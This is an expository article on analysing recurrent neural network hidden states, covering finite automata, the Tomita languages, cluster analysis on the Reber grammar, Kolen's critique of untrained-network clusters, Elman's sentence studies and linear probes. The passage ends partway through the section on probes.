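# Analysing the hidden states of recurrent neural networks, from cluster analysis to automaton extraction

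## Recurrent networks and finite automata

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is the network's only memory, so an early element can affect a later output only through it. A finite automaton also reads a sequence one symbol at a time, but it is much simpler: it has a fixed, finite number of states, and a small diagram shows everything it can do.

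Researchers have looked for automata inside trained networks since the late 1980s, when *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) applied cluster analysis to hidden states. Others then built procedures for extracting an automaton from a trained network. Extraction is attractive because a person can check a four-state diagram by hand but can't read a rule off a matrix of weights. However, the automaton may be a product of the extraction procedure rather than of the network.

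### Two maps and a starting vector

Two functions and a starting hidden state define a recurrent network. If h is the old hidden state, x the current input, h′ the new hidden state and y the output, then

h′ = f(h, x)  and  y = g(h′).

For sequences of symbols, x is usually a one-hot vector. The network has one input unit per symbol, and the unit for the current symbol is set to 1 while the rest are set to 0. The state space is the set of all values the hidden state can take. With N hidden units whose activations lie between 0 and 1, the state space is an N-dimensional cube.

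Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, uses nearly the same definition, except that he lets the output depend directly on the old hidden state and the input. He deliberately leaves the weights out of the definition. Most extraction methods only need to run f and g, so how training produced the two functions matters little.

The designs differ in f. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described the simple recurrent network. After each step the network copies its hidden activations, one for one and with a fixed weight of 1.0, onto a set of context units. At the next step the context units and the input units together feed the hidden units through trainable weights. In symbols,

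h′ = σ(Uh + Vx + b),

where U and V are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants and σ squashes each component into a bounded range. Elman's units stay between 0 and 1, as with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Many later versions use the hyperbolic tangent, which runs from −1 to 1.

In a simple recurrent network the old hidden state and the input add up. A second-order network multiplies them:

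h′ᵢ = σ(Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ hⱼ xₖ).

In a second-order network, each weight W acts on the product of one hidden unit and one input unit. With one-hot input, only one xₖ is nonzero, so each symbol in effect selects its own weight matrix and applies it to the hidden state. An automaton likewise has a separate set of transitions for each symbol. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that this makes the transitions easy to learn. In preliminary runs, they found that first-order networks, which add the hidden and input terms instead of multiplying them, converged less often and more slowly. The design also affects extraction. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) compared five designs and got the best and most stable automata from second-order networks. Much of the evidence on extraction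 comes from these networks, which hardly anyone uses for practical work.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates and a second vector, called the memory cell. Gates are units with values between 0 and 1 that multiply other activations, and so control how much the network keeps, writes and passes on. For extraction, the LSTM's hidden state is both vectors together. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has gates but no separate cell, and blends the old hidden state with a newly computed candidate.

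### Accepting a string and predicting the next symbol

Researchers train these networks on one of two tasks. In the first, the network reads a whole string, then accepts it if a chosen output is high and rejects it if that output is low. In the second, the network predicts the next symbol at every step.

Elman trained his network to predict the next item in a sequence. One of his test sequences had 3,000 bits, in which every third bit was 1 if the two random bits before it differed and 0 if they matched. After 600 passes through the sequence, the network's error dropped at every third bit. It stayed high at the other bits, which no predictor could anticipate because they were random.

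Giles and colleagues regard learning to accept or reject strings as harder than learning to predict the next symbol. It provides less training signal, since the network gets one label per string instead of an error at each symbol. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, chose a task between the two and trained their networks to accept or reject every prefix of each string.

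A predictor can serve as an acceptor with a threshold on its outputs. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) counted a string as accepted when, at each step, the output for the letter that actually came next was above 0.3. They chose 0.3 because their grammar mostly offered two equally likely next letters, so a well-trained output should be near 0.5 for each, and in practice it sometimes fell a little lower. A grammar with ten equally likely continuations would need a different threshold, so the set of strings that a predictor "accepts" depends partly on the experimenter's choice of threshold.

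### Deterministic finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, consists of a finite alphabet Σ, a finite set Q of states, a start state q₀ in Q, a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state δ(q, a) for each state q and symbol a, and a set F of accepting states. The automaton starts in q₀ and reads the string one symbol at a time, using δ to determine each next state. It accepts the string if it ends in a state in F. A language here is a set of strings, and it is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it.

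A finite automaton with four states can recognise the binary strings that do not contain 000. Until 000 occurs, the automaton is in q₀, q₁ or q₂, depending on whether the input so far ends in zero, one or two 0s. Once 000 has occurred, it is in q₃. Reading a 0 moves it to the next state and reading a 1 returns it to q₀, except that it never leaves q₃. It accepts a string if it finishes in any state other than q₃.

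An automaton needs a separate state for each class of equivalent prefixes. Two prefixes u and v are equivalent, for a language L, if for every continuation w the string uw is in L exactly when vw is. The prefixes 10 and 0110 are equivalent here because both end in a single 0, so any continuation that produces 000 after one also produces it after the other. The prefixes 0 and 00 are both in the language but are not equivalent, since adding a 0 turns the first into 00, which is allowed, and the second into 000, which is forbidden. Working through the remaining cases gives four classes, so no three-state automaton can accept this language.

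John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the general result in the late 1950s: a language L is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes of equivalent prefixes. If two prefixes bring a DFA for L to the same state, every continuation has the same outcome for both, so they are equivalent, and there can be no more classes than states. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the states of a DFA. The symbol a leads from the class of u to the class of ua, which is well defined because equivalent prefixes stay equivalent when the same symbol follows both. The DFA starts in the class of the empty string and accepts in the classes whose members belong to L. This is the minimal DFA, with one state per class, the fewest possible. Any other DFA for L of that size is the same one with the states renamed. A language such as "some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s" has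 infinitely many classes, so no DFA recognises it.

Minimisation turns any DFA into the minimal one for its language. Suppose a procedure has returned a five-state automaton for the strings without 000, with a separate start state s that duplicates q₀, since 0 leads from both to q₁ and 1 leads from both to q₀. The algorithm first discards any states that no string reaches, of which there are none here. It then sorts the states into two blocks, accepting {s, q₀, q₁, q₂} and rejecting {q₃}, and splits a block whenever some symbol sends two of its members to different blocks. On 0, q₂ goes to the rejecting block and the other accepting states do not, so q₂ splits off. Then q₁ splits off, because 0 now takes it to the block of q₂. No symbol separates s from q₀, so the algorithm merges them.

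Minimisation doesn't change which strings an automaton accepts, so it can't correct a wrong one. It does make results comparable, because many automata that look different when extracted reduce to the same minimal one, as Omlin and Giles (1996) point out in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*.

### Why automaton states might show up among hidden states

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) and a recurrent network each consist of a start state, a map from state and symbol to next state, and a map from state to a decision to accept or reject. If hidden units could take only the values 0 and 1, a network of N units would have at most 2ᴺ hidden states and would be a finite automaton. With continuous units the state space is infinite, so treating the network as a finite automaton needs justification.

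Suppose a network classifies every string of a regular language correctly, and two prefixes u and v lead it to the same hidden state. For any continuation w, f and g then receive the same values after u as after v, so the network classifies uw and vw the same way. Since these classifications are correct, u and v are equivalent. Prefixes that are not equivalent therefore have different hidden states, and the reachable hidden states fall into finitely many groups, one for each state of the minimal DFA.

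The argument does not establish where those groups lie. One class of prefixes may have infinitely many hidden states, scattered anywhere in the cube and interleaved with those of another class. Giles and colleagues hypothesise that each group forms a compact region, well apart from the others. This is an empirical hypothesis, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, say that the methods they review depend on it. Omlin and Giles found some direct support for it. They trained a network with four hidden units on the strings without 000, plotted its hidden states for each pair of units, and saw clusters. Jacobsson cautions that early researchers often generated their training strings with a finite-state machine, which may have predisposed the field to look for such machines in the networks.

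### The Tomita languages

An extracted automaton is easier to judge when the correct one is known, so most studies use seven small regular languages over 0 and 1 that Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982. The string counts in the table come from Watrous and Kuhn's *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. The state counts include a rejecting state that no symbol leaves, if the language needs one.

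| Language | Strings in the language | States of the minimal DFA | Members among the 2,047 strings up to length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | No odd-length run of 0s anywhere after an odd-length run of 1s | 5 | 652 |
| 4 | No 000 | 4 | 1,103 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 683 |
| 6 | Numbers of 0s and 1s that differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 683 |
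| 7 | A run of 0s, then of 1s, then of 0s, then of 1s, where any run may be empty | 5 | 561 |

The definitions vary slightly between papers. Wang and colleagues say that in language 3, an even-length run of 0s must immediately follow every odd-length run of 1s. Read literally, this rule allows 100110, which the wording in the table excludes. Merrill and Tsilivis use the letters a and b instead of 0 and 1.

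The languages also differ greatly in how rare their members are, which affects any score. A network that rejects every string is right on 99.7% of the strings up to length 10 for language 2. At length 100, half of all strings belong to language 5, about one in 3,800 to language 4, and fewer than one in 10²⁴ to language 7. A random test set of long strings would almost certainly contain no member of language 7. Merrill and Tsilivis therefore draw half of their strings from the language.

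Tomita's own training samples are small, with only 20 strings for language 4. Watrous and Kuhn trained five second-order networks on those 20 strings, and the best network correctly classified 61% of the strings up to length 10. When they trained on a random tenth of the strings up to length 10, one of the five networks correctly classified every string up to length 15. The languages are small but still in use. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) trained first- and second-order networks on all seven.

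### Fidelity and accuracy

An extracted automaton's fidelity is how often it agrees with the network, and its accuracy is how often it agrees with the true language. A network's accuracy is defined in the same way. Suppose a network trained on language 4 accepts all eight strings of length 3, although 000 is not in the language. On these strings, an automaton that also accepts all eight has a fidelity of 8/8 and an accuracy of 7/8, while the correct DFA has a fidelity of 7/8 and an accuracy of 8/8.

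Watrous and Kuhn found with language 1 that an extracted automaton can either reproduce a network's errors or correct them. One of their networks failed on the strings of nine and ten 1s, and the automaton they extracted from it likewise accepted only short runs of 1s. Another network made no errors up to length 15 but failed on a string of 100 1s, after its hidden units had begun to oscillate at around the thirtieth symbol. They extracted the correct automaton for the language from this network, and it accepts the long string. This automaton is better than the network for recognising the language, but it misdescribes what the network does on the strings where the network fails.

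### A toy network

The extraction methods are easier to follow on a network small enough to compute by hand. The network below is an invented example that was not trained, and its numbers do not come from actual weights. It recognizes Tomita's language 4, the binary strings that do not contain 000. Its single hidden unit starts at 0.1 and takes only four values.

| Hidden state | What the network has read | Next hidden state on 0 | Next hidden state on 1 | Verdict |
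|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No 0 at the end | 0.4 | 0.1 | Accept |
| 0.4 | One 0 at the end | 0.6 | 0.1 | Accept |
| 0.6 | Two 0s at the end | 0.9 | 0.1 | Accept |
| 0.9 | Three or more 0s in a row, at the end or earlier | 0.9 | 0.9 | Reject |

The output function g accepts when the hidden state is below 0.75. On the string 00100, the hidden state starts at 0.1, moves through 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4, and ends at 0.6, so the network accepts. On 10001, it moves through 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.9 and stays there, so the network rejects.

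The four values correspond one to one to the states q₀ to q₃ of the minimal DFA, so a correct extraction has to return that automaton. The values are deliberately spaced unevenly. The closest two, 0.4 and 0.6, have the same accept/reject output and differ only in their transition on input 0. A trained network has at least several hidden units, and its hidden states for one class of prefixes usually form a cloud of nearby points instead of the toy network's single value.

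## Recording and clustering hidden states in networks that learned a small grammar

Researchers first interpreted hidden states by finding which ones lie close together. The technique, hierarchical cluster analysis, came from work on networks without recurrence. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, traces it to a suggestion by Stephen Hanson. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg applied it to NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, and found that its hidden units separated vowels from consonants. Elman clustered the hidden states of a recurrent network that predicted words. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland used a small artificial grammar instead, so they could check the clusters against its known structure.

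### From hidden states to a tree

The experimenter freezes the weights of the trained network so that a given string always produces the same hidden states. For each test string, the experimenter resets the hidden state to its starting value, feeds in the symbols one at a time, and saves the hidden state after each symbol together with the prefix that led to it. A program then computes the Euclidean distance √(Σᵢ(hᵢ − kᵢ)²) between every pair of saved vectors h and k.

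The clustering starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters until only one remains. A common measure of the distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs with one vector from each. The resulting tree records which clusters joined and at what distance.

On the string 01000, the toy network has the hidden states 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 after the prefixes 0, 01, 010, 0100 and 01000, respectively. Clustering these states by average distance gives the following tree.

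| Step | Clusters that join | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 010 | 0 |
| 2 | {0, 010} and 0100 | 0.2 |
| 3 | {0, 010, 0100} and 01 | 0.367 |
| 4 | {0, 010, 0100, 01} and 01000 | 0.525 |

The distance in step 3 is the mean of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5.

The number of clusters depends on where the tree is cut. A cut at distance 0.1 leaves four, which match the four states of the minimal DFA. A cut at 0.3 leaves three and puts 0 in the same cluster as 0100, although these prefixes are not equivalent. A cut at 0.45 leaves two clusters, the accepted prefixes and the rejected one. The result also depends on which strings are used. With the string 1000, which visits each of the four values once, 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from the middle pair, so the program has to break a tie.

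### The Reber grammar

In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) trained their network on a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had used to study how people learn artificial languages. The grammar is a graph whose arcs are labelled with letters, and each path from node 0 to node 5 spells a string.

| Node | First arc | Second arc |
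|---|---|---|
| 0 | T to node 1 | P to node 2 |
| 1 | S to node 1 | X to node 3 |
| 2 | T to node 2 | V to node 4 |
| 3 | X to node 2 | S to node 5 |
| 4 | P to node 3 | V to node 5 |
| 5 | End of string | |

TXS and PTVV are both grammatical. Each letter labels two arcs, so the current letter alone does not determine which letters may follow. After TX the next letter is X or S, while after TXX it is T or V.

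The simple recurrent network had three hidden units. It was trained to predict the next letter in 60,000 random strings of 3 to 30 letters, averaging 7. Each string was generated by choosing between two arcs at each node, each with probability 0.5.

For the main test, Cleeremans and colleagues drew 70,000 strings at random from the five letters and an end symbol, and applied the 0.3 threshold to the network's outputs to decide which strings it accepted. The network accepted all the grammatical strings, which made up only 0.3% of the total, and rejected all the others. This result alone is limited evidence, because a network that rejected everything would have scored 99.7%, and if all six symbols were equally likely at each draw, about three quarters of the grammatical strings would have been TXS or PVV. But the network also accepted all of 20,000 strings generated from the grammar, and on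 grammatical strings of more than 100 letters it predicted exactly the permitted letters at every step.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues published some hidden states of a network of this kind in 1991. The activations of its three hidden units were 0.84, 0.00 and 0.28 after T, 0.74, 0.00 and 0.93 after TX, and 0.06, 0.09 and 0.99 after TXX. The states after TX and TXX both follow an X, but they are 0.69 apart, and the network correctly predicts different letters from them. The states after T and TX are 0.66 apart, even though X and S are the permitted letters in both cases. These states must also differ, because the next X leads from node 1 to node 3 after T, but from node 3 to node 2 after TX. Some three-unit networks did not develop this separation and could not distinguish the first X of a string from the second.

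When Cleeremans and colleagues clustered the hidden states from a small set of grammatical strings, the clusters matched the nodes of the grammar. The cluster for node 5, for example, contained some prefixes ending in V and others ending in S. They concluded that the network closely approximates the automaton for the grammar. The context units hold a hidden state that identifies the current node, and the network combines it with the next letter to produce a hidden state that identifies the next node.

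### Paths within nodes, and networks with spare units

Within the cluster for a node, the hidden states divide further according to the path that led there. At node 5, prefixes ending in VV, PS and SXS form separate groups. At node 3, the prefixes TX, TSX and TSSX produce three slightly different hidden states, all near one another, whereas an automaton would be in exactly the same state after each.

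The match between clusters and nodes also depends on the size of the network. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on the same task, and it met their criterion after only 20,000 strings. A network of this size can still recognise the grammar perfectly, but only nodes 4 and 5 had a single cluster each. The hidden states for nodes 1, 2 and 3 split into separate clusters depending on the last arc. Node 4 has only one incoming arc and so could not have split this way. Node 5 was therefore the only node where the larger network grouped hidden states reached by different arcs.

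One should expect this if the network has spare capacity, since the task doesn't force it to group equivalent prefixes together. Three units leave little room for several versions of each node, while 15 leave plenty, and the extra versions do no harm. An automaton built from the larger network's clusters would have several states for one node, and minimisation would merge them. Jacobsson says researchers later found that extraction typically produces such oversized automata at first, which is why most extraction methods include a minimisation step.

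### How the clusters form during training

In 1988, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had already tracked how the clusters changed during training, using 12 strings from a smaller version of the grammar, and described three phases.

In the first phase, the network learns which letters can follow each letter, regardless of context. After 100 passes through the training strings, the hidden states grouped by letter, and letters with similar successors lay together. The network produced almost identical outputs after the two S arcs, although the grammar allows different continuations after each. The network cannot use its context units yet, because they hold copies of hidden states that keep changing as the input weights change. Adjustments to the context weights are therefore inconsistent from one pass to the next and cancel out.

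In the second phase, each letter has a stable hidden state, so the context units reliably indicate the previous letter. By about 700 passes, the network clearly distinguishes the two occurrences of the same letter. In the third phase, it learns to use the smaller differences that earlier letters leave behind.

In their 1991 paper, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues measured this progression more finely. They trained a 15-unit network on all 43 grammatical strings of 3 to 8 letters. At 21 points during training, they compared its outputs with the best possible predictions from the last letter, the last two letters, and so on up to six. Before training, plain letter frequencies fitted the outputs best. At 50 and 100 passes, predictions from a single letter fitted best, and after that the best fit moved gradually to longer contexts, so the phases are stages in a continuous process.

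### When the path matters

In the original grammar, what may follow a node does not depend on the path to it. Cleeremans and colleagues made the path matter by limiting strings to eight letters. The prefixes TSSXXV and TSSSXXV lead to the same node, so without the limit they can continue in the same ways. With the limit, TSSXXV, which has six letters, can be followed by V or PS, but TSSSXXV, which has seven, can be followed only by V.

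The 1991 paper also describes a 15-unit network trained on 21 of the 43 strings that obey the length limit. After TSSXXV, the network's outputs were 0.54 for P and 0.48 for V, and after TSSSXXV they were 0.02 and 0.97. The prefixes differ only by one extra S, several letters back. On the 22 strings left out of training, the network made 165 predictions, of which 10 included a wrong letter and another 10 missed a permitted one. To learn the length limit, the network used differences between hidden states at the same grammar node, which had served no purpose in the first experiment.

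Hidden states do not always retain information about the path. In a further experiment, the last letter of each string had to match the first, T or P, and a copy of the Reber grammar generated the letters in between. Cleeremans and colleagues were thinking of natural language, where a verb must agree with its subject across a relative clause. When the probabilities in the middle stretch were the same after T as after P, a 15-unit network trained on 2.4 million letters did not distinguish the two cases at all and predicted both final letters.

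They then biased the middle stretch slightly, so that some arcs were more likely after T and others after P. A network trained on these strings predicted the correct final letter in 66.9% of cases and the wrong one in 11.3%, and favoured neither clearly in the remaining 21.8%. Accuracy was very high for short middle stretches and fell to chance at seven letters. The test strings came from the unbiased grammar, in which the middle letters did not depend on the first, so the network had to carry information about the first letter through the middle stretch.

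The difference comes from backpropagation, the training procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If the correct predictions in the middle stretch are the same after T as after P, backpropagation pushes the hidden states of the two cases together and erases the trace of the first letter. A small bias makes the first letter slightly useful at each step, so training preserves that trace.

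In the later paper, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues shortened the middle stretch by removing its loops and trained on 900,000 examples. Training without bias had failed completely before, but the network now got 75% of the final letters right, so the dependency is hard but not impossible to learn without bias. A network trained with a stronger bias, 0.8 against 0.2 at one node, got all of them right. They also trained networks of four sizes, from 7 to 120 hidden units, on pairs of strings such as PSSSP and TSSST, where the letters in the middle carry no information. More hidden units helped, but at every size the training time rose exponentially with the number of letters in the middle.

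### Graded state machines

A finite automaton for the matching-letter grammar needs two complete copies of the middle stretch, one for strings that began with T and one for strings that began with P. The simple recurrent network used something closer to one copy. When Servan-Schreiber and colleagues clustered its hidden states, those for the same position in the middle stretch after different first letters were closer to each other than to those for other positions after the same first letter. The first letter shifts each hidden state only a little, an effect they call shading. They named the simple recurrent network a "graded state machine" because its states can differ by degrees.

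The name describes how the hidden states are arranged more than any gain in computing power. Two variants of a node could be counted as two automaton states, and Servan-Schreiber and colleagues accept that their length-limited network still behaves like a finite-state machine. But the states of an automaton have no distances between them, so q₁ is no closer to q₂ than to q₃. In the network, nearby hidden states pass through the same weights and lead to similar results, so what the network learns about the middle stretch after T mostly carries over to the same stretch after P.

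Shading is a problem when reading automaton states off a cluster tree, because it makes the distance between two hidden states a poor guide to whether their difference matters. A cut that puts both shades of a node in one cluster correctly recovers the position in the middle stretch, but it loses the first letter, which is the only information that determines the last letter.

### Clusters in untrained networks

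Some of the clusters exist before any training. In the 1988 paper's tree for the untrained network, the hidden states already group by letter and then, within each letter, by the letters before it. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues attributed this grouping to the recurrent connections.

Kolen gave an untrained network with two hidden units random weights, ran all Reber strings of up to eight letters through it, and clustered the hidden states. They grouped by the last two letters. In the Reber grammar, these letters always determine the node. For example, TX can only end at node 3 and XX only at node 2. Each of these small clusters therefore belongs to a single node, although the network has learned nothing. Random second-order networks behaved in the same way. Kolen concluded that the most cited discovery about trained recurrent networks has nothing to do with training, and that cluster analysis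 of their hidden states is not justified.

His explanation is that each input symbol shrinks the state space. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the argument in exact form. Suppose there is a constant C below 1 such that, for every symbol a and any two hidden states h and k,

|f(h, a) − f(k, a)| ≤ C |h − k|.

Reading the same symbol then brings any two hidden states closer together. If two prefixes end in the same r symbols, the bound applies r times. Two hidden states in the N-dimensional cube start at most √N apart, so after the shared symbols they are at most Cʳ√N apart, a limit that shrinks as r grows.

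Small weights guarantee such a constant. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4, so C is at most a quarter of the largest factor by which the matrix U can stretch a vector. The networks in the 1991 paper started with random weights between −0.5 and 0.5. With three hidden units, U can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 1.5, so C is at most 0.375. Before training, the hidden states of two prefixes with the same last two letters are therefore less than 0.25 apart, and those of two prefixes with the same last four letters are less than 0.04 apart. The input weights shift the hidden state differently for each letter, which separates the groups.

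This does not explain everything in the 1989 tree, however. Shrinkage groups prefixes by their last letter first. It would put TX and XX on the same branch, although they end at different nodes, and it would separate prefixes ending in PS from prefixes ending in VV, although both end at node 5. The trained three-unit network's clusters instead followed the nodes, regardless of the last letter. Training is the likely cause, and Kolen allows that the prediction task makes the network arrange its clusters to suit the output layer. His criticism is much stronger against the subdivisions by path, and against the 15-unit network, whose clusters for nodes 1, 2 and 3 followed the last arc, because an untrained network could have produced those groupings.

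Tiňo and colleagues measured how much training improves predictions based on a network's hidden states. They ran a sequence through a network with 16 hidden units, divided the hidden states into clusters, and counted how often each symbol followed each cluster. They then used these counts, instead of the network's output layer, to predict the next symbol. They built such predictors before and after training and compared them with Markov models that predict the next symbol from the last few symbols, using more or fewer depending on the context. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is equivalent to uniform guessing.

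| Sequence | Best Markov model | Clusters before training | Clusters after training | Output of the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, coded as four symbols | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Strings such as 1243, whose second half mirrors the first | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

An untrained network did almost as well as a trained one on the laser data, where the recent past is enough for good predictions. On the mirrored strings, where 3 must pair with an earlier 1 and 4 with an earlier 2, training greatly improved the score, bringing it near the best possible value of about 0.48. Clusters in an untrained network are therefore useful because they summarise recent symbols, although Kolen dismissed them. Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every trained network with its untrained version and with a Markov model. The Reber grammar is a poor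 test by that standard, because the last two letters are enough to determine the node.

### The missing transitions

A cluster tree also leaves out the order in which the network visits its hidden states. In the tree for the string 01000, the prefix 0 is in one cluster and 01 in another, but the tree does not record that reading a 1 leads from the first cluster to the second. Elman wrote in 1990, in a passage that Jacobsson quotes, that "the temporal relationship between states is lost" and that one would like to see the trajectories.

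This mattered little in the Reber studies because the researchers knew the grammar, so they could label each cluster with a node and take the transitions from the grammar's diagram. That is not possible when the grammar is unknown, or when the network has solved the task in some other way. Jacobsson adds that the distance between hidden states can mislead, because the output layer may treat two nearby states differently and two distant ones alike. In a recurrent network, the same can happen at every later step.

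The recordings contain the missing information, since they include the hidden states after both 0 and 01, and the symbol between them is known. Recovering an automaton requires dividing the state space into regions and noting which region each symbol leads to from each region. The first extraction algorithm divided the space with a regular grid.

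## Reading word classes and sentence structure from hidden states

Because nobody has a diagram of English like the one for the Reber grammar, researchers who trained networks on sentences compared the hidden states with grammatical categories such as noun, plural and relative clause.

### Word classes in averaged hidden states

Elman used a program to generate 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. He joined them into one stream of about 27,000 words, without marking where sentences ended, and trained a simple recurrent network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word. The one-hot inputs contained no information about meaning or word class, so the network could learn the classes only from word order. After six passes through the text, its output vectors were close to the vectors of actual frequencies for the possible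 next words, with an average cosine of 0.916 between them, where 1 would mean that they were proportional.

He then recorded the trained network's hidden state after every word of the text. A tree of 27,000 hidden states is too large to print, so he averaged all the hidden states that followed the same word and clustered the 29 averages. The resulting tree separated verbs from nouns. The verbs divided into those that need an object, those that can take one and those that cannot. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Breakable things and foods formed groups among the inanimate nouns.

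Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging can produce groups like these without any learning. The preceding words also affect the hidden state, and nouns of the same class follow the same kinds of words, so their average hidden states are similar even in an untrained network. In response, Elman also clustered all the individual hidden states. Every occurrence of a word fell into the branch for that word, and the higher branches were the same as before.

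This check removes the averaging, but the preceding words still influence every hidden state. Hidden states in Kolen's untrained networks also clustered by the latest symbols. Running the same analysis on the network before training would show how much of the tree comes from learning, but the paper reports no such comparison.

In a further experiment, Elman replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", whose input pattern the network had never received, and ran 10,000 new sentences through the network without further training. The average for "zog" took the same place in the tree that "man" had held. He compares this to a person guessing the meaning of a new word from its context. The result also supports Plate's point, because the network had learned nothing about "zog" itself, so the word's place in the tree could only have come from the surrounding words.

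### Sentence structure as a path through the state space

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) moved on to sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who mary chases feed cats". The verb "feed" has to agree with "boys", although "mary" is closer. The verb "chases" normally needs an object after it, but here "boys" already fills that role.

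The grammar allows relative clauses inside relative clauses without limit, so no finite automaton can recognise all its sentences. After "boys who girls who dogs", at least three verbs must follow, and each additional "who" and noun requires one more. Prefixes that need different numbers of verbs are not equivalent, so there are infinitely many classes of equivalent prefixes.

A network with 70 hidden units could not learn the task when it was trained on the full mixture of sentences from the start. Elman therefore trained it in four phases of 10,000 sentences each, raising the share of sentences with relative clauses from 0 to 25, 50 and finally 75%. After this training, the network predicted that "boys who mary chases" would be followed by a verb that agreed with "boys", not by another object.

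To find out how the network did this, he used principal component analysis, which replaces the axes of the state space (one per hidden unit) with new axes along which the hidden states vary most. The analysis has four steps.

1. Record the trained network's hidden states h₁ to hₙ on the training sentences.
2. Compute their mean m and their covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σₖ (hₖ − m)(hₖ − m)ᵀ. Each entry of C measures how strongly two hidden units vary together.
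3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v of length 1 for which Cv = λv. The number λ is the variance of the hidden states along v. Sort the directions from the largest λ to the smallest.
4. For any hidden state h, compute its coordinate v·(h − m) along each direction of interest.

An invented example with two hidden units shows why this can help. Suppose the hidden states are (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) inside a relative clause, and (0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.6) outside one. Neither unit separates the two cases, because the inside and outside values alternate on each unit. The first principal component is the sum of the two units, up to scaling. It has a variance of 0.08 and doesn't separate the cases either. The second is the difference between the units, also scaled, and has a variance of 0.02. Its value is −0.14 for both hidden states inside the clause and 0.14 for both outside.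 A component with little variance can therefore separate cases that the first component doesn't.

Elman plotted how these coordinates changed from word to word. On the second component, the paths of "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" separated at the first word. They stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase" and came together at the main verb, after which the number of the subject no longer matters. The first and third components distinguished the three types of verb.

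The first and eleventh components showed the depth of embedding. A main clause followed a characteristic path from subject to verb to object, and a relative clause followed a similar path, shifted to one side. A relative clause inside another shifted the path again. The pattern deteriorated after about three levels of embedding, which limits how deeply the network can track agreement.

These plots show the order of the hidden states, which a cluster tree leaves out, but only for the plotted sentences. With 70 components to choose from, some may separate a few sentences by chance. Elman reports that the embedding pattern held for all sentences of the same form, which makes chance less likely in that case. The plots also showed distinctions that the task does not require. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the two relative clauses followed different paths, although the depth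 of embedding does not affect which words may come next.

### Single units that follow quotes and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, examined individual units in LSTMs trained to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. They coloured each character of a text according to the value of one unit in the memory cell. One unit started high at the beginning of each line and decreased with every character until the line break. Another was active inside quotation marks. Others tracked comments in the code or its indentation depth.

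The quote unit stayed active through a quotation of about 230 characters. Backpropagation had carried errors back through only 100 characters, so training could not directly reinforce a longer memory. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the unit first developed on shorter quotations and then also worked on longer ones.

Karpathy and colleagues also compared the LSTM with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. Line breaks in *War and Peace* come about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted them much better than this model did. The LSTM must therefore keep some information about its position in the line, plausibly in the line-length unit. However, the researchers did not switch this unit off to see whether the predictions got worse, so the network may have relied on other units.

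### Probes for a hypothesised variable

Looking at units one at a time misses any variable that the network spreads over several of them. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) tested for such variables in GRUs with 15 hidden units, trained to calculate nested sums. The paper considered two ways of doing the calculation.

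A recursive strategy works out the innermost brackets first and stores the earlier results until it needs them. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total of the whole expression and otherwise stores only whether to add or subtract the next number. The two strategies give different intermediate values for (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)).

| Value immediately after reading | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
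| Recursive strategy, within the current brackets | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |
| Cumulative strategy, for the whole expression | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 |

For each strategy, Hupkes and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the current value from the hidden state. They called this model a diagnostic classifier, though it is now usually called a probe. Their probe was linear, meaning its estimate was a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a constant, w·h + b, so it could do little of the arithmetic itself.

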